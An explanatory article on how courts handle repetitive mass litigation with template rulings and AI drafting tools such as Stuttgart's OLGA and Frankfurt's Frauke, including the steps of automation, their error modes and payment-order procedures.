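# Using AI to issue template rulings in repetitive mass court cases

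## What are repetitive mass applications, and how do courts handle them today?

A repetitive mass application is one of many court filings that raise the same legal question on nearly the same facts. For example, air passengers sue for a fixed sum because their flight landed late, car buyers sue a manufacturer over the same engine software, and Facebook users sue over the same data leak. Legally, each filing is a separate case with its own parties and file number, and the court must decide each one, even if the judge has already written the same decision several hundred times.

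Courts mostly decide repetitive mass applications with template rulings, which are decisions made of pre-written text into which someone inserts the details of the case, such as names, dates and amounts. An individualised judgment, by contrast, is a decision whose outcome depends on weighing facts or arguments particular to one case, such as whether a witness is lying or which parent a child should live with. The wording of a decision does not reliably show which type it is. Many individualised judgments contain standard paragraphs on costs, and a judge may write new text for a flight claim that every colleague would have decided the same way.

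### Many people once, or one person again

Objections repeat in two ways. Parallel objections occur when many people each make the same objection for the first time, as the Facebook users do. A renewed objection occurs when one person loses and then makes the same objection again. A common German example is a rejected asylum seeker who files a follow-up application. The court statistics in MiGAZIN's *Asylklagen 2026* (2026), an article from a German migration magazine, count suits over first and follow-up applications together.

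A court handling a parallel objection has to compare the file with other people's files and decide whether any difference matters, whereas for a renewed objection it has to check the same person's earlier file to see whether anything is new. Some laws require the second check. German asylum law opens a new procedure on a follow-up application only if there are new elements, and the European Convention on Human Rights bars an application that is substantially the same as an earlier one unless it contains relevant new information.

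Standard text can serve for both parallel and renewed objections, but it fails for different reasons. A template for parallel objections fails when the file doesn't belong with the others. A template for renewed objections amounts to a finding that nothing is new, so it fails when there is a new fact that nobody had in mind when writing the text, such as an arrest warrant that arrived last month. Habit probably makes such a fact easier to miss, because a clerk who has seen nine empty repeats from one person is likely to read the tenth quickly.

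### How many there are

In certain cases, EU law entitles passengers to 250, 400 or 600 euros, depending on the distance, for a cancelled flight or a delay of more than three hours. In 2025 the local courts near 19 major German airports received more than 121,000 suits for these sums, according to German Judges' Association figures in Particle.news' *German Courts Strained by 121,000 Air Passenger Claims*. That was roughly 10,000 fewer than in 2024 but 44 per cent more than five years earlier. At Königs Wusterhausen, the court responsible for Berlin's airport, passenger suits make up about 93 per cent of civil filings.

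The numbers have dropped further since. The news agency dpa's *Weniger Fluggastklagen gegen Airlines* (2026) reported in September that the courts at the 20 largest airport locations counted 53,150 suits in the first half of 2026, a fifth fewer than a year before. The association still expected more than 100,000 for the year if the trend held. Both reports tie the volume partly to online portals that pursue claims for a share of the money. Defendants also affect the volume. Cologne's filings fell from about 41,300 in 2024 to 22,491 in 2025, and Particle.news links the fall to Lufthansa's push to settle out of court. If that is right, one airline's settlement policy has reduced the courts' work more than any software has so far.

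The other big German caseload is asylum. Rejected applicants brought 71,885 suits in the administrative courts in 2023, 100,494 in 2024 and 143,221 in 2025, according to figures from the judges' journal *Deutsche Richterzeitung* reported in osna.fm's *Asylum Rejections Trigger Record 143,000 Lawsuits, Straining Germany's Courts*. Growth varied widely by state. The administrative judges' association BDVR says in its *Stellungnahme zum Anstieg der Verfahren an den Verwaltungsgerichten* (2026) that cases grew in 2025 by about 20 per cent in North Rhine-Westphalia and Berlin, 50 per cent in Hamburg and around 70 per cent in Saxony-Anhalt. Average waiting times had fallen from 26.5 months in 2021 but rose again to 15.3 months in the first half of 2026, with more than 196,000 cases open, according to MiGAZIN.

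Asylum suits from the same country share a political situation, the reports about it and often a legal question, but the rest of each file is personal, so it would be a mistake to treat all 143,221 as repetitive mass applications. In the first half of 2026, 3,529 people whom the migration office had refused won protection through a court decision, and another 1,809 won it because the office changed its own decision. Pro Asyl, a refugee organisation, takes such figures as a sign of careless refusals. The German government disagrees. It says that conditions in the home country or in the person's life may change while the suit is pending, and that a court may judge the person's credibility differently from the office, an issue that seldom decides a flight claim. Whichever side is right about the quality of the refusals, these are reasons why an asylum ruling often can't be a template ruling.

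### What the Strasbourg court does

Courts used templates long before AI. German judges keep collections of text blocks for costs, interest and the standard defences, and court offices have forms for much of the rest. The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which hears complaints against 46 states, has gone further than most courts by creating whole procedures for repetitive cases.

The European Court of Human Rights has four sizes of bench: a single judge, a committee of three, a chamber of seven and a Grand Chamber of 17. It generally sends each application to the smallest bench that may decide it. A single judge may reject a clearly inadmissible application but may not find a violation. Lawyers from the court's registry prepare the files, the judge decides, and the rejection is final. Single judges rejected 27,488 applications this way in 2025, according to the court's *Annual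 Report 2025* (2026). That was 71 per cent of all the applications the court decided that year. For a long time applicants got only a standard letter. Since 2017 the court has sent a signed decision with somewhat fuller reasons, though it can still reject a group of complaints as a whole.

Committees of three judges deal with applications that may well succeed but raise only points the court has already settled. They can also join many applications and decide them in one judgment. The European Court of Human Rights' *Analysis of statistics 2025* (2026) reports 622 committee judgments covering 5,985 applications, nearly ten per judgment, compared with 286 chamber judgments covering 1,010. A typical committee judgment on prison conditions, for example, starts with a few pages of standard reasoning and ends with a table listing each applicant, the prison, the dates and the award. Such a judgment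 is close to a pure template ruling, though three judges still adopt it.

In a pilot judgment, the European Court of Human Rights picks one case from a large group, identifies the defect in national law or practice behind all of them, and tells the state to fix it and compensate the other people affected through a domestic process. The first was *Broniowski v. Poland* (2004), which concerned property that families had lost beyond the Bug River when Poland's borders moved after the Second World War. Nearly 80,000 people were in the same position. If the state complies, the court does not have to write rulings in the other cases.

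States don't always comply quickly. At the end of 2025, governments had yet to fully implement 3,889 Strasbourg cases, of which 2,727 were repetitive, *Universul.net* reported in *Romania manages to close 'repetitive' European court rulings*. The pilot procedure now plays a small part in the court's own backlog. Only 1,065 of the 53,450 pending applications were classed as awaiting government action after a pilot judgment, while about 38,300 were before committees. About 8,300 more individual applications come from armed conflicts over which states are suing each other. In principle, the court leaves those until it has decided the common questions in the interstate case.

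These procedures have not kept the backlog down for long. The court cut it by 11 per cent in 2025, but by the end of October 2026 it was back up to 59,800 applications, of which 46,600 were before committees, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Statistics 1/1-31/10/2026* (2026). The growth is therefore in the category where the law is mostly settled. The court has automated routine letters and the standard declarations that parties use to settle a case. It is also exploring AI for administrative tasks, but its *Annual Report* rules out any role for AI in deciding cases.

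### Germany's lead cases

A lead case is one that a court decides in full so that it or other courts can apply the answer to similar pending cases. Any supreme court produces lead cases through its normal work, as long as a suitable appeal reaches it and continues to judgment. In German mass litigation, appeals often ended early. A party that expected to lose at the Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof, BGH), the highest civil court, could settle or withdraw its appeal, which left the legal question open for every lower court. The bill that went to the Bundestag gave this as the reason for a new lead-decision procedure, which took effect at the end of October 2024.

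The BGH may now designate a pending appeal as the lead case if its legal questions matter for many other proceedings. The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright points out that the statute sets no minimum number of parallel cases, which leaves the choice to the court's discretion, and that the court should choose the appeal with the widest range of open questions. The court must wait until the other side has responded or a month has passed since the grounds of appeal were served. It then sets out the legal questions, which it answers even if the parties drop the appeal. The answers do not formally bind the lower courts, but a judge with 300 similar files has good reason to follow them.

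The BGH designated its first lead case immediately. In 2021 it had emerged that unknown people had scraped (automatically collected) the personal data of Facebook users, and thousands of them sued the parent company, Meta, in Germany. The BGH's *Leitentscheidungsverfahren zu Ansprüchen aufgrund eines Scraping-Vorfalls bei Facebook* (2024), an order of 31 October 2024, made one of these suits the lead case. The law firm Heuking (2024) explains that nobody withdrew the appeal, so the court decided the case by ordinary judgment on 18 November and did not use its new power to answer without a live appeal. It held that losing control over one's data can be damage in itself, without proof of further harm, and suggested that about 100 euros might be appropriate.

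According to Freshfields (2024), the firm that defended Meta, the company had won more than 6,000 judgments dismissing such suits in full by October 2024, a success rate above 85 per cent. Freshfields had an interest in making the suits look hopeless. Any dismissal that rested only on the absence of further harm was wrong by the standard the BGH set a few weeks later. It is unclear how many dismissals did. Judges wrote these rulings without AI. When courts copy an answer across many cases before the question is settled, they also copy any mistake in it, and some losing parties will have run out of appeals before it is corrected.

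Cases can also continue after the courts have settled the legal question they share. German courts have been hearing suits over illegal emissions software in diesel cars for years, and in February 2026 the BGH (2026) was still sending one back for a new hearing. The regional court in Leipzig had first decided that case in 2021.

### The five steps of a template ruling

A flight claim is a convenient example for taking the work apart, because so little in it is open to dispute.

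The process starts with intake, when the court receives the claim in a form it can work with. For decades, claims arrived as lawyers' letters that set out the facts in no standard order. In March 2025, Germany's federal justice ministry opened a portal that asks air passengers standard questions, tells them whether they may have a claim and then generates the suit. Seven courts near larger airports accepted these suits digitally at the start (dpa-AFX, 2025). Since April 2026, Germany has also been trying out an online procedure for payment claims up to 10,000 euros, usually without an oral hearing, according to a notice from the Cologne bar (RAK Köln, 2026). The court in Königs Wusterhausen joined on 1 October, for flight claims only.

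The next step is extraction, which means finding set facts in the file and recording them as data. In a flight case, these are the flight number, the date, the distance, the scheduled and actual arrival times, and the airline's excuse, if it offers one. The distance determines the amount of compensation. A portal that asks for these facts one by one has already done half of this step, though the airline's reply still tends to arrive as prose. *Online Civil Court Procedure*, the project page of DigitalService, the federal government's software unit, describes collecting facts this way as a gain for the courts as well as for citizens.

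Grouping means sorting cases into classes that are meant to receive the same ruling. For example, all passengers on one flight whose airline blames the same strike would form a natural class. Courts can also group cases much more coarsely without software. According to a paper from North Rhine-Westphalia's justice ministry (Justiz NRW, 2025), each of the state's seven administrative courts has sole responsibility for asylum cases from a particular cluster of home countries, with some exclusions. The judges at each court therefore see the same questions repeatedly.

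Grouping can also miss exceptions, which are files that look like the others but contain something the template does not answer. The higher regional court in Nuremberg had such a case in June 2025 (OLG Nürnberg, 2025). The claimant was a Facebook user like thousands of others, and the court started from the BGH's lead judgment. But the leaked record in this case held only a mobile number and the person's gender, with no name. The court found that this claimant had suffered no damage and dismissed the suit. Someone had to check what the leaked record contained and see that it mattered. A system that recorded only "claimant affected by leak: yes" would have wrongly grouped this file with the others.

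After the cases are grouped, a person or a system chooses the text for each ruling. Most flight claims need one of three texts: the claim is granted, dismissed because of extraordinary circumstances, or dismissed because the delay was too brief. But if a passenger sells the claim to a company in another EU country and the airline argues that the transfer is void, the court also needs paragraphs on which country's rules govern legal services. The local court at Munich's airport dealt with this issue in an October 2025 ruling on a cancelled flight, AG Erding's *Wirksamkeit und Nichtigkeit der Abtretung eines Anspruchs auf Ausgleichszahlung wegen Flugannullierung* (2025). When such an issue comes up often enough, the court's answer to it becomes a standard text block, and cases that once needed individual treatment become routine.

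The last step is sign-off, when a judge approves the prepared ruling and legally turns the draft into a decision. This can take anywhere from three seconds to an hour.

### Degrees of automation

Courts can automate these steps separately, and most arguments about "AI judges" get muddled because people have different steps in mind. The table shows who does what at four rough levels of automation. It omits intake, which can be digital at any level.

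| | Extraction | Grouping | Choice of text | Sign-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text blocks | clerk or judge | clerk or judge | clerk or judge | judge |
| Form-filling software | clerk or judge, as data entry | clerk or judge | clerk or judge; software inserts the data | judge |
| Drafting system | software | software | software proposes | judge |
| Fully automated decision | software | software | software | nobody |

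Strasbourg's automated letters belong in the second row of the table. The third row covers drafting systems, software that prepares rulings a judge must adopt before they take effect. Germany's best-known attempts at such systems are OLGA, for diesel appeals in Stuttgart, and Frauke, for flight claims in Frankfurt. They are less established than the publicity suggests. In September 2026, the judges' association told dpa that the courts still had no mature application for the large number of passenger suits.

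A fully automated decision takes effect without anyone considering the individual file. Courts make few such decisions. The usual example is an automated payment order, which a creditor can get for a debt that nobody has yet disputed.

The last two rows differ widely on paper, but in practice the difference depends on what the judge does before signing. One judge might open the file, check the arrival time against the airline's record and read the defence, while another might approve 80 drafts in a batch after looking at a summary screen. Both use a drafting system and both sets of rulings carry a judge's name, but the batch may include files that no person has considered.

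## How does an AI system turn thousands of similar files into draft rulings?

OLGA (Oberlandesgericht-Assistent, or "higher regional court assistant") is the most useful German example of a drafting system because judges use it on real cases. The higher regional court in Stuttgart launched it in 2022 with the state justice ministry and IBM. Mercedes and Porsche have their headquarters in the city, and almost every first-instance ruling on a diesel claim there went to appeal. By 2023 more than 13,000 diesel appeals were pending and hundreds more arrived each month, according to *Artificial intelligence in proceedings relating to the so-called 'Dieselgate' scandal* (Spoenle, 2026). Four senates (panels of appeal judges) worked only on diesel cases.

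The files were alike because the law firms worked from standard forms, but they were still slow to process. An appeal could run past 180 pages, and the few facts that mattered appeared in a different place each time. *KI-basierte Massenverarbeitung in der Justiz*, a set of slides by an IBM engineer (Metz, 2024), describes how a judge used to skim the pleadings for the deciding facts, compare them with the senate's list of case groups, and copy them into a prepared order. The groups and prepared orders already existed when the software, OLGA, took over the searching, sorting and copying.

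### What the judges define first

Before OLGA can sort any files, the judges have to specify which facts to look for, such as the vehicle type, the engine, the emissions standard and whether the manufacturer has recalled the car. They also have to specify the case groups, which the senates derive from their own earlier rulings. A group might include all cases about cars with a certain engine and emissions standard that were never recalled, with one prepared text for all of them.

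Judges from the four senates worked this out in workshops with IBM's developers, partly by moving digital sticky notes around in video calls. According to Metz, the prototype took five weeks to build and three months to scale up for daily work. Spoenle says it took about six months to get from idea to use.

Most of the legal thinking goes into writing these lists. When a senate decides that a recall matters and the dealer's sales pitch doesn't, it is in effect ruling on every future file in the group. A fact that isn't on the list can't change the grouping, even if most of the appeal is about it. That is how a system could have missed the exception in the Nuremberg Facebook case.

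### Finding the facts and sorting the files

For each case, OLGA analyses the judgment under appeal, the grounds of appeal and the other side's reply. It first identifies the sections within each document, which matters because a German judgment sets out the facts that both sides accept separately from those that only one side asserts. A mileage of 84,000 km in the undisputed part of the judgment is much safer to use than the same number in the claimant's brief.

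OLGA then looks for each fact on the list, wherever it appears and however the lawyer has phrased it. A keyword search would struggle because one brief gives "odometer reading at the hearing" and another mentions in passing how far the client has driven. Metz explains that older language software learns such a task from many hand-labelled examples, while large language models need only a few. Stuttgart had plenty of training material because its civil senates had kept electronic files since 2019.

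The judge sees a table listing each case's extracted facts and proposed group, and can correct the grouping. Each fact links to the passage it came from, so checking it takes a few seconds, though judges may not do so.

Spoenle reports that in quite a few cases the software finds several values for the same fact, or contradictory ones, and can't assign the file to a group. A judge then sorts the file by hand. These failures are fairly harmless because they are visible. A wrong value that looks plausible is worse. If OLGA records the mileage at purchase as the mileage at the last hearing, nothing in the table looks odd and the case moves on to the next step.

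Grouping similar files is useful even when no template ruling follows. A presiding judge can filter for appeals involving the same engine, emissions standard and claimants' lawyers, and hear them all on one day.

### Filling in the order

German appeal courts normally hold a hearing. Section 522(2) of the code of civil procedure allows a senate to dismiss an appeal without one if its judges unanimously find that the appeal obviously has no prospect of success. The case must also raise no question of general importance, require no full judgment to develop the law or keep it consistent, and present no other reason for a hearing. The court must first send the parties a notice explaining why it intends to dismiss the appeal, and the appellant can respond.

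The court uses standard text twice, in the notice and again in the final order. OLGA selects the text that the senates have prepared for the group and inserts the purchase price, the date of purchase, and the mileage at purchase and at the last hearing, leaving the rest unchanged. The appellant's response to the notice is a good chance to catch an exception, because a lawyer can use it to point out that the client's car is different, but someone has to read the response.

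### How the templates went out of date

The senates soon had to stop using much of this. Until then, most claims over the disputed software had failed because the buyer couldn't show that the manufacturer had deliberately deceived customers. In Case C-100/21, a regional court in Ravensburg, also in the Stuttgart court's state, asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether EU emissions rules gave the buyer of a Mercedes a claim even without proof of this. In June 2022 Advocate General Athanasios Rantos, whose opinions to the CJEU are advisory, sided with the buyers on the main point.

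That opinion caused what Spoenle describes as a partial setback for dismissals under section 522(2), because a senate can hardly call an appeal obviously hopeless while the European Court of Justice is considering the question on which it depends. The scheduling of hearings continued as before.

On 21 March 2023 the CJEU held that the emissions rules protect individual buyers as well as the public. On 26 June 2023 the BGH applied that ruling to German law. A buyer can now claim "differential damage" of 5 to 15 per cent of the purchase price without proving intent, but can't return the car for a refund on this basis.

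OLGA extracted facts as well after these rulings as before, but a correctly extracted fact now led to a wrong legal result. Nothing in the files would have shown this, because the change came from a case in another court. Judges who were following the news from Luxembourg held the dismissals back. If the senates had used the old text to dismiss several thousand appeals in early 2022, those buyers would have been in the same position as Facebook claimants who lost before the BGH's lead judgment.

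A higher court can take years to correct a single order. In May 2026, the BGH set aside an order that one of Stuttgart's senates had issued in November 2023 (BGH 2026). OLGA may not have been used for that order. But if a prepared text contained a mistake, a senate could keep using it for two and a half years before the BGH overturned an order based on it.

The new law also required facts that many files lacked because nobody had needed them before. To work out what a buyer is still owed, the court has to know the car's current value, and for that it needs the current mileage, the chassis number and the date of first registration. The four senates agreed on the wording of one order asking the parties for the missing data, and the project team began connecting OLGA to a commercial database of used-car values.

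In 2024, the senates tested the new procedure on their oldest cases, choosing those in which the existing data suggested that no damage was left. Each senate sent the order in at most 100 cases to avoid swamping the court's offices or the lawyers. The senates then gradually extended the procedure to all pending appeals.

### Calculating whether any damage remains

A buyer who has driven a car for eight years and can still sell it has had some value for the money. Four amounts go into the calculation:

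- P, the purchase price
- D, the differential damage, for example 10 per cent of P
- U, the value of the use so far, which is P multiplied by the kilometres driven since purchase and divided by the kilometres the car could still be expected to run when the buyer got it
- R, the residual value, meaning what the car would fetch today or what the buyer got for it

The BGH treats P − D as the car's true value on the day of purchase. Use and residual value reduce the damages only to the extent that together they exceed this true value:

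Remaining damage = D − (U + R − P + D), where the bracket and the result are each set to zero if negative.

The damages reach zero once U + R is at least P, because the buyer has then recovered the whole price in driving and resale value. OLGA finds these cases, along with those in which the mileage had already passed a set threshold when the buyer sued, and refers them to the judges for possible dismissal without a hearing.

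Figures from a claimant in a case published by the law firm Gansel Rechtsanwälte show how sensitive the result is to the assumptions. The car had cost €20,100 and later sold for €9,400. Assuming a total life of 250,000 km, the use was worth €9,847.20. The resale price and the value of the use add up to €19,247.20, leaving damage of €852.80. The claimant also argued that 250,000 km was far too low and that the car would last at least 350,000 km. The table shows the results under different assumptions, taking the differential damage as 10 per cent and the car as new at purchase, which would mean that the buyer drove about 122,500 km.

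| Assumed total life of the car | Value of use (U) | Use plus resale (U + R) | Damages left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 km | €12,309 | €21,709 | €0 |
| 250,000 km | €9,847 | €19,247 | €853 |
| 350,000 km | €7,034 | €16,434 | €2,010 |

So the same driver with the same car can get nothing or the full amount, depending on one number that somebody has to estimate. The claimant also wanted the court to use the actual sale price instead of a database value. A database value €1,000 above the sale price would have reduced the claim to zero. The arithmetic is mechanical, but the expected life of a car and the choice between a real and a theoretical price are legal decisions. Once the senates build them into the formula, the software applies them to every file.

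If some damage remains, OLGA can calculate the amount and fill in a letter that gives the parties the senate's provisional view and invites them to settle. This spares them a long wait for a hearing.

A positive result still doesn't prove the claim. *Erwerbskausalität als Voraussetzung für Differenzschadensersatz*, a February 2026 judgment from Munich's higher regional court (OLG München), requires that the deception caused the buyer to agree to the purchase on those terms. A court may start from general experience of how car buyers behave, but it must check whether the evidence in the case supports or weakens that assumption. For example, a buyer who knew about the software and bought the car anyway would be an exception, and the price and mileage fields wouldn't show this.

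### What happened to the backlog

Of more than 28,000 diesel appeals filed in Stuttgart, fewer than 5,000 were left in autumn 2025. Spoenle credits the extended use of OLGA with reducing the number quickly. This is probably partly right, because a tool that picks out the exhausted claims saves the senates from preparing hearings for people who can't win.

But OLGA's effect must have been smaller than these numbers make it look. The 28,000 figure covers all appeals ever filed, including those that ended before OLGA was running. A fairer starting point is the roughly 13,000 appeals pending in 2023, plus any filed later.

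Several other things changed in the same period. The BGH's ruling of June 2023 settled the question that had held up the dismissals, which would have let the court decide many cases with or without software. Four senates were working on diesel appeals alone. New cases also became scarce. Spoenle reports that filings in the lower courts rose slightly after the ruling, then fell so fast in 2025 that there was less pressure to build a similar tool for those courts. Some claimants may also have done the calculation themselves when the court asked for their current mileage, and dropped their appeals.

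Spoenle doesn't say how many appeals ended in an order that OLGA filled in, which would be the most useful figure. A comparison with an appeal court that had many diesel cases but no such tool would also help. Without either, it is unclear how much of the drop is due to OLGA.

### Frauke, MAKI and other tools for flight claims

The tools for flight claims are less advanced than those for diesel appeals, although flight claims look easier to automate. Frauke, the "Frankfurt electronic judgment configurator", dates from 2022 and also came from IBM. It extracts the flight data from the pleadings, then proposes text blocks that fit both the data and the operative part of the judgment, which orders payment or dismisses the claim. It fills the blocks with the data, and the judge finishes the document with a few changes. Someone therefore has to settle the outcome before the software can propose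 reasons for it.

Brandenburg wanted to use Frauke at the local court in Königs Wusterhausen and set aside €200,000 for AI in each of its 2023 and 2024 budgets, according to *AI project for air passenger complaints to come*, a news agency report carried by Aussiedlerbote. Little seems to have come of this plan. The *Grundlagenpapier KI 2026*, an inventory of court AI projects published in April 2026 by the presidents of Germany's higher regional courts, lists Frauke as a completed demonstrator. For Königs Wusterhausen it lists a different tool, a chatbot for searching a database of flight rulings.

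MAKI (AI assistance in mass proceedings) is now the larger project. Lower Saxony leads it, several other states have joined, and the regional courts in Hildesheim and Osnabrück are testing it. It structures and summarises files and sets the parties' arguments side by side, so it helps mainly before drafting. Baden-Württemberg plans to take part in a test on flight claims. The German government's *Einsatz, Chancen und Risiken künstlicher Intelligenz in der Justiz* (2026), an answer to a parliamentary question, describes MAKI as support for judges and notes that the EU's AI Act in principle classes software that supports judicial decisions as high-risk.

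The local court at Munich's airport, in Erding, is closer to automatic drafting. It is piloting software that extracts data from the claim and drafts a judgment for selected types of flight case. If the software uses only the claim, a judge still has to deal with the airline's reply, which is usually what makes a flight case difficult.

Of the flight tools on the presidents' list, only the simplest is in regular use. Cologne's local court has a program that recognises flight claims with an ordinary search function, without AI, and copies the names and addresses into the court's case system, so clerks no longer type them in.

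### Fixed text and generated text

OLGA and Frauke fill in text that people have written, whereas a language model generates new text for each case, word by word, based on patterns in its training data and the contents of the file.

With fixed text, judges can read every sentence before its first use. The typical errors are a wrong value in a gap, a block from the wrong group, a block that no longer reflects the law, and no response to an argument that none of the blocks cover. The same error can affect hundreds of rulings, but because it is identical in all of them, a court that finds a wrong paragraph can search for every ruling that contains it.

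Generated text can respond to an argument that nobody foresaw. It can also cite a precedent that doesn't exist, include a fact that isn't in the file, or omit an argument while appearing complete. Two passengers from the same flight may get different reasons for their rulings. These errors may occur in one ruling and not the next, so there is no single faulty paragraph to search for. The reasoning is also harder to reconstruct than that of a rule-based system. The court presidents compare checking a rule-based system to tracing a decision tree with a finger, which isn't possible with a neural network.

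Many systems combine fixed text with machine learning. OLGA's sentences are fixed, but software trained on examples picks out the facts that go into them. A correctly worded paragraph can therefore contain a wrong fact, such as the wrong mileage.

Brazil's courts have gone further in using AI to generate text. *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025) describes several of their systems. Athos, at the Superior Court of Justice, groups appeals that raise similar questions, and staff used it for 40 per cent of the recurring legal issues that the court formally recognised in 2020 and 2021. The same court's newer system, Logos, helps to draft rulings. At the state court in Rio de Janeiro, ASSIS drafts rulings from the case file and existing case law when a judge asks. An older program at Brazil's Supreme Court, VICTOR, sorts appeals into 28 known topics and returns "inconclusive" when it can't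 place one, which is a useful feature for any grouping system.

The state court in Minas Gerais has a tool called Radar, which also groups matching appeals. A panel there reportedly used it to dispose of some 280 of them together in 2018. The quality of such a decision depends on how accurately the tool groups the appeals.

Since 2025, Brazilian rules have required a person to review generated text before it goes into a decision, and judges may not ask a generative system what the outcome should be. The ban on asking about outcomes is hard to follow in practice, because a draft judgment has to grant or dismiss the claim. A judge who requests a full draft without naming a result therefore also receives a suggested result. Frauke avoids this problem because its design starts from the outcome.

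Poland's justice ministry has been working on an assistant for judges in disputes over Swiss-franc loans, where many borrowers challenge similar exchange-rate clauses in their banks' standard contracts. These cases should suit fixed text because a court can group them by bank and contract version and calculate the sums from payment records. But EU law on unfair contract terms protects only consumers, so a borrower who bought a flat to run a business from it would be an exception.

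In China, a court in Hangzhou has used a system called Xiao Zhi since 2019, at first for simple financial disputes. It now analyses filings, summarises the dispute, evaluates evidence and drafts documents, and in one much-publicised case it helped to take a dispute from start to finish in under 30 minutes. The Supreme People's Court added FaXin, a national language model for legal work, in 2024. According to Ferrari and colleagues, FaXin alerts supervisors when a judge's decision differs from its recommendation, and the record counts in the judge's performance review. A Stuttgart judge can move a file to another group without these consequences. The Chinese arrangement can also reinforce errors, because rulings that judges have aligned with the software become training data for later versions.

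### One flight claim, step by step

Suppose a flight between two EU cities 1,900 km apart lands 3 hours and 40 minutes late. A passenger sues for compensation, and the airline pleads extraordinary circumstances, citing a thunderstorm.

Regulation 261/2004 still applies. It sets compensation at €250 for flights of up to 1,500 km, €400 for longer flights within the EU and other flights of up to 3,500 km, and €600 for the rest. This passenger was delayed by more than three hours and is due €400 unless the airline's defence succeeds. A delay of under four hours can halve the €600 for the longest flights, but that rule doesn't apply here.

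| Question | Answer in this case | Mechanical? |
|---|---|---|
| Does the regulation apply? | Yes, the flight left from an EU airport | Yes |
| How far was it? | 1,900 km, so €400 | Yes |
| How late was it? | 3 h 40 min, over the threshold | Yes, if both sides accept the times |
| Was the event extraordinary? | A storm can be | Partly, as case law covers the common types |
| How much of the delay did it cause? | Depends on the evidence | Only the subtraction |
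| Could the airline have avoided the delay? | Depends on the evidence | No |
| Which text, and what interest? | Follows from the answers above | Yes |

The first three questions involve looking things up, but a system can still get them wrong. For connecting flights, the distance is measured directly from the first airport to the final destination, whatever route the passenger took. The arrival time is when the aircraft's first door opens, so a system that extracts the touchdown time will understate the delay by some minutes. This makes no difference when the delay is 3 hours and 40 minutes, but it might decide the case when the delay measured at touchdown is 2 hours and 55 minutes.

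The storm defence is harder to assess. The airline has to prove that the event was outside its normal activity and its control, that it caused the delay, and that even taking all reasonable measures would not have prevented it. EU case law has settled the first point for many common events, so a system can store those answers as a list. For example, a bird strike counts as extraordinary, while an ordinary technical fault or a strike by the airline's own staff over pay generally doesn't.

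For the second point, the CJEU held in a 2017 case about a bird strike that a court must deduct the part of the delay that the extraordinary event caused and count only the rest towards the three hours. The airline therefore needs to attribute more than 40 minutes to the storm. If, according to its records, the storm closed the runway for 35 minutes, 3 hours and 5 minutes remain and the passenger gets €400. If the closure lasted 70 minutes, 2 hours and 30 minutes remain, and the passenger gets nothing if the airline also did what it reasonably could.

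Software can do this subtraction easily. But suppose the 35-minute closure cost the aircraft its take-off slot, and the next one was 90 minutes later. The airline will blame the storm for the whole delay. The passenger will reply that a better-organised airline would have got an earlier slot or had a spare aircraft ready. A judge has to weigh these arguments, and passengers on the same plane may get different answers if their lawyers bring different evidence.

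A fixed-text system could wrongly insert its standard paragraph for airlines that give no details, even though this airline attached a log. A language model would probably mention the slot, but it might get the number of minutes wrong in an otherwise convincing paragraph.

Many airlines make the case simpler than this. If the whole defence is the word "weather", the airline has not met its burden of proof, and the standard text granting the claim fits. The judge then confirms that the defence contains nothing more.

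The last step, drafting the operative part, is mechanical again. This part orders the airline to pay €400 plus interest, normally at five percentage points above the base rate. AG Erding used the same standard formula in the judgment on assigned claims, where the amount was €250.

A template for this claim will also need updating soon because the EU has reformed the regulation, after a vote of 646 to 12 reported in the European Parliament's *Air passenger rights* (2026). *What the EU's 2026 Passenger Rights Reform Means for You* (2026), by the claims company SkyRefund, explains that the new law entered into force on 22 October 2026, but most of its rules apply only from 23 October 2027, and flights before that date stay under the old ones. The three-hour threshold and the €250 to €600 range remain.

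Airlines will have 30 days to pay or to explain which extraordinary circumstances they rely on, according to CAPA's *EU Parliament approves upgraded air passenger rights*. The reform also includes a list of such circumstances. *EU lawmakers agree to improve air passenger rights* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, describes the list as in line with the CJEU's rulings. The list should make the fourth question in the table easier to automate, but it won't show how long a storm delayed a flight or whether a spare aircraft was available.

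German passengers generally have until the end of the third year after the flight to sue, so courts will need both old and new templates until at least the end of 2030 and will choose between them by flight date.

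## Where are decisions already issued without a judge reading each file?

European courts issue payment orders by the million, and in most of these cases no judge reads the file. A payment order is a court order to pay a specific sum or hand over a specific object. The creditor states on a form who owes how much and what for, and the court checks the form and issues the order with little or no examination of whether the debt exists. If the debtor pays, the matter is over. If the debtor objects in time, the creditor can't enforce the order and has to prove the claim before a judge in ordinary proceedings. If the debtor does nothing, the order becomes enforceable, and a bailiff may eventually take the money from the debtor's bank account.

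The procedure is based on the assumption that most people who ignore a bill know they owe the money, so asking them whether they dispute it is cheaper than trying the case. The court checks only whether anyone contests the debt, not whether the debt exists. This requires a form, a deadline and a reliable address, and a computer can handle the form and the deadline at least as well as a clerk.

### Germany's machine-processed orders

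Section 689 of the German code of civil procedure allows courts to process payment orders by machine, normally by the next business day. The states introduced this in stages between October 1982 and 2009, according to *Die maschinelle Bearbeitung der gerichtlichen Mahnverfahren* (2021), a brochure from the states' coordinating office (Koordinierungsstelle für das automatisierte Mahnverfahren). Central courts now handle the cases, and some of these courts serve several states.

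Flight and diesel claims look rare next to payment-order cases. North Rhine-Westphalia alone received 1,802,138 payment-order cases in 2025, according to the state justice ministry's table *Geschäftsentwicklung der Mahnsachen vor den Amtsgerichten* (JM NRW, 2026). Its local courts received 211,809 ordinary civil suits that year (JM NRW, *Geschäftsentwicklung der Zivilprozesssachen vor den Amtsgerichten*, 2026), so there were more than eight payment-order cases for every such suit.

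In Germany's order for payment procedure, a company that claims €900 from a customer and describes the debt as a loan doesn't have to attach the contract or explain how the debt arose. Šijanski and Barber's *The German order for payment procedure (Mahnverfahren)* describes a catalogue of 46 standard types of claim, as it stood around 2006, in which a loan was number 4. The company enters the catalogue number, the amount, the names and addresses, and the court that should hear the case if the customer objects. It pays a sixth of the court fee for an ordinary suit.

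The court's program then checks whether the application meets the requirements of the procedure, whether it was filed in the right court, and whether the form is complete. If something is missing, the program sends the company a letter with a reply form. A few checks concern the substance of the claim. The program refuses an order if the interest rate is above the legal limit, and it refers claims for unusually large sums to a *Rechtspfleger*, a legally trained court officer who is not a judge. An application based on an invented loan of €900 at a lawful interest rate would pass all these checks.

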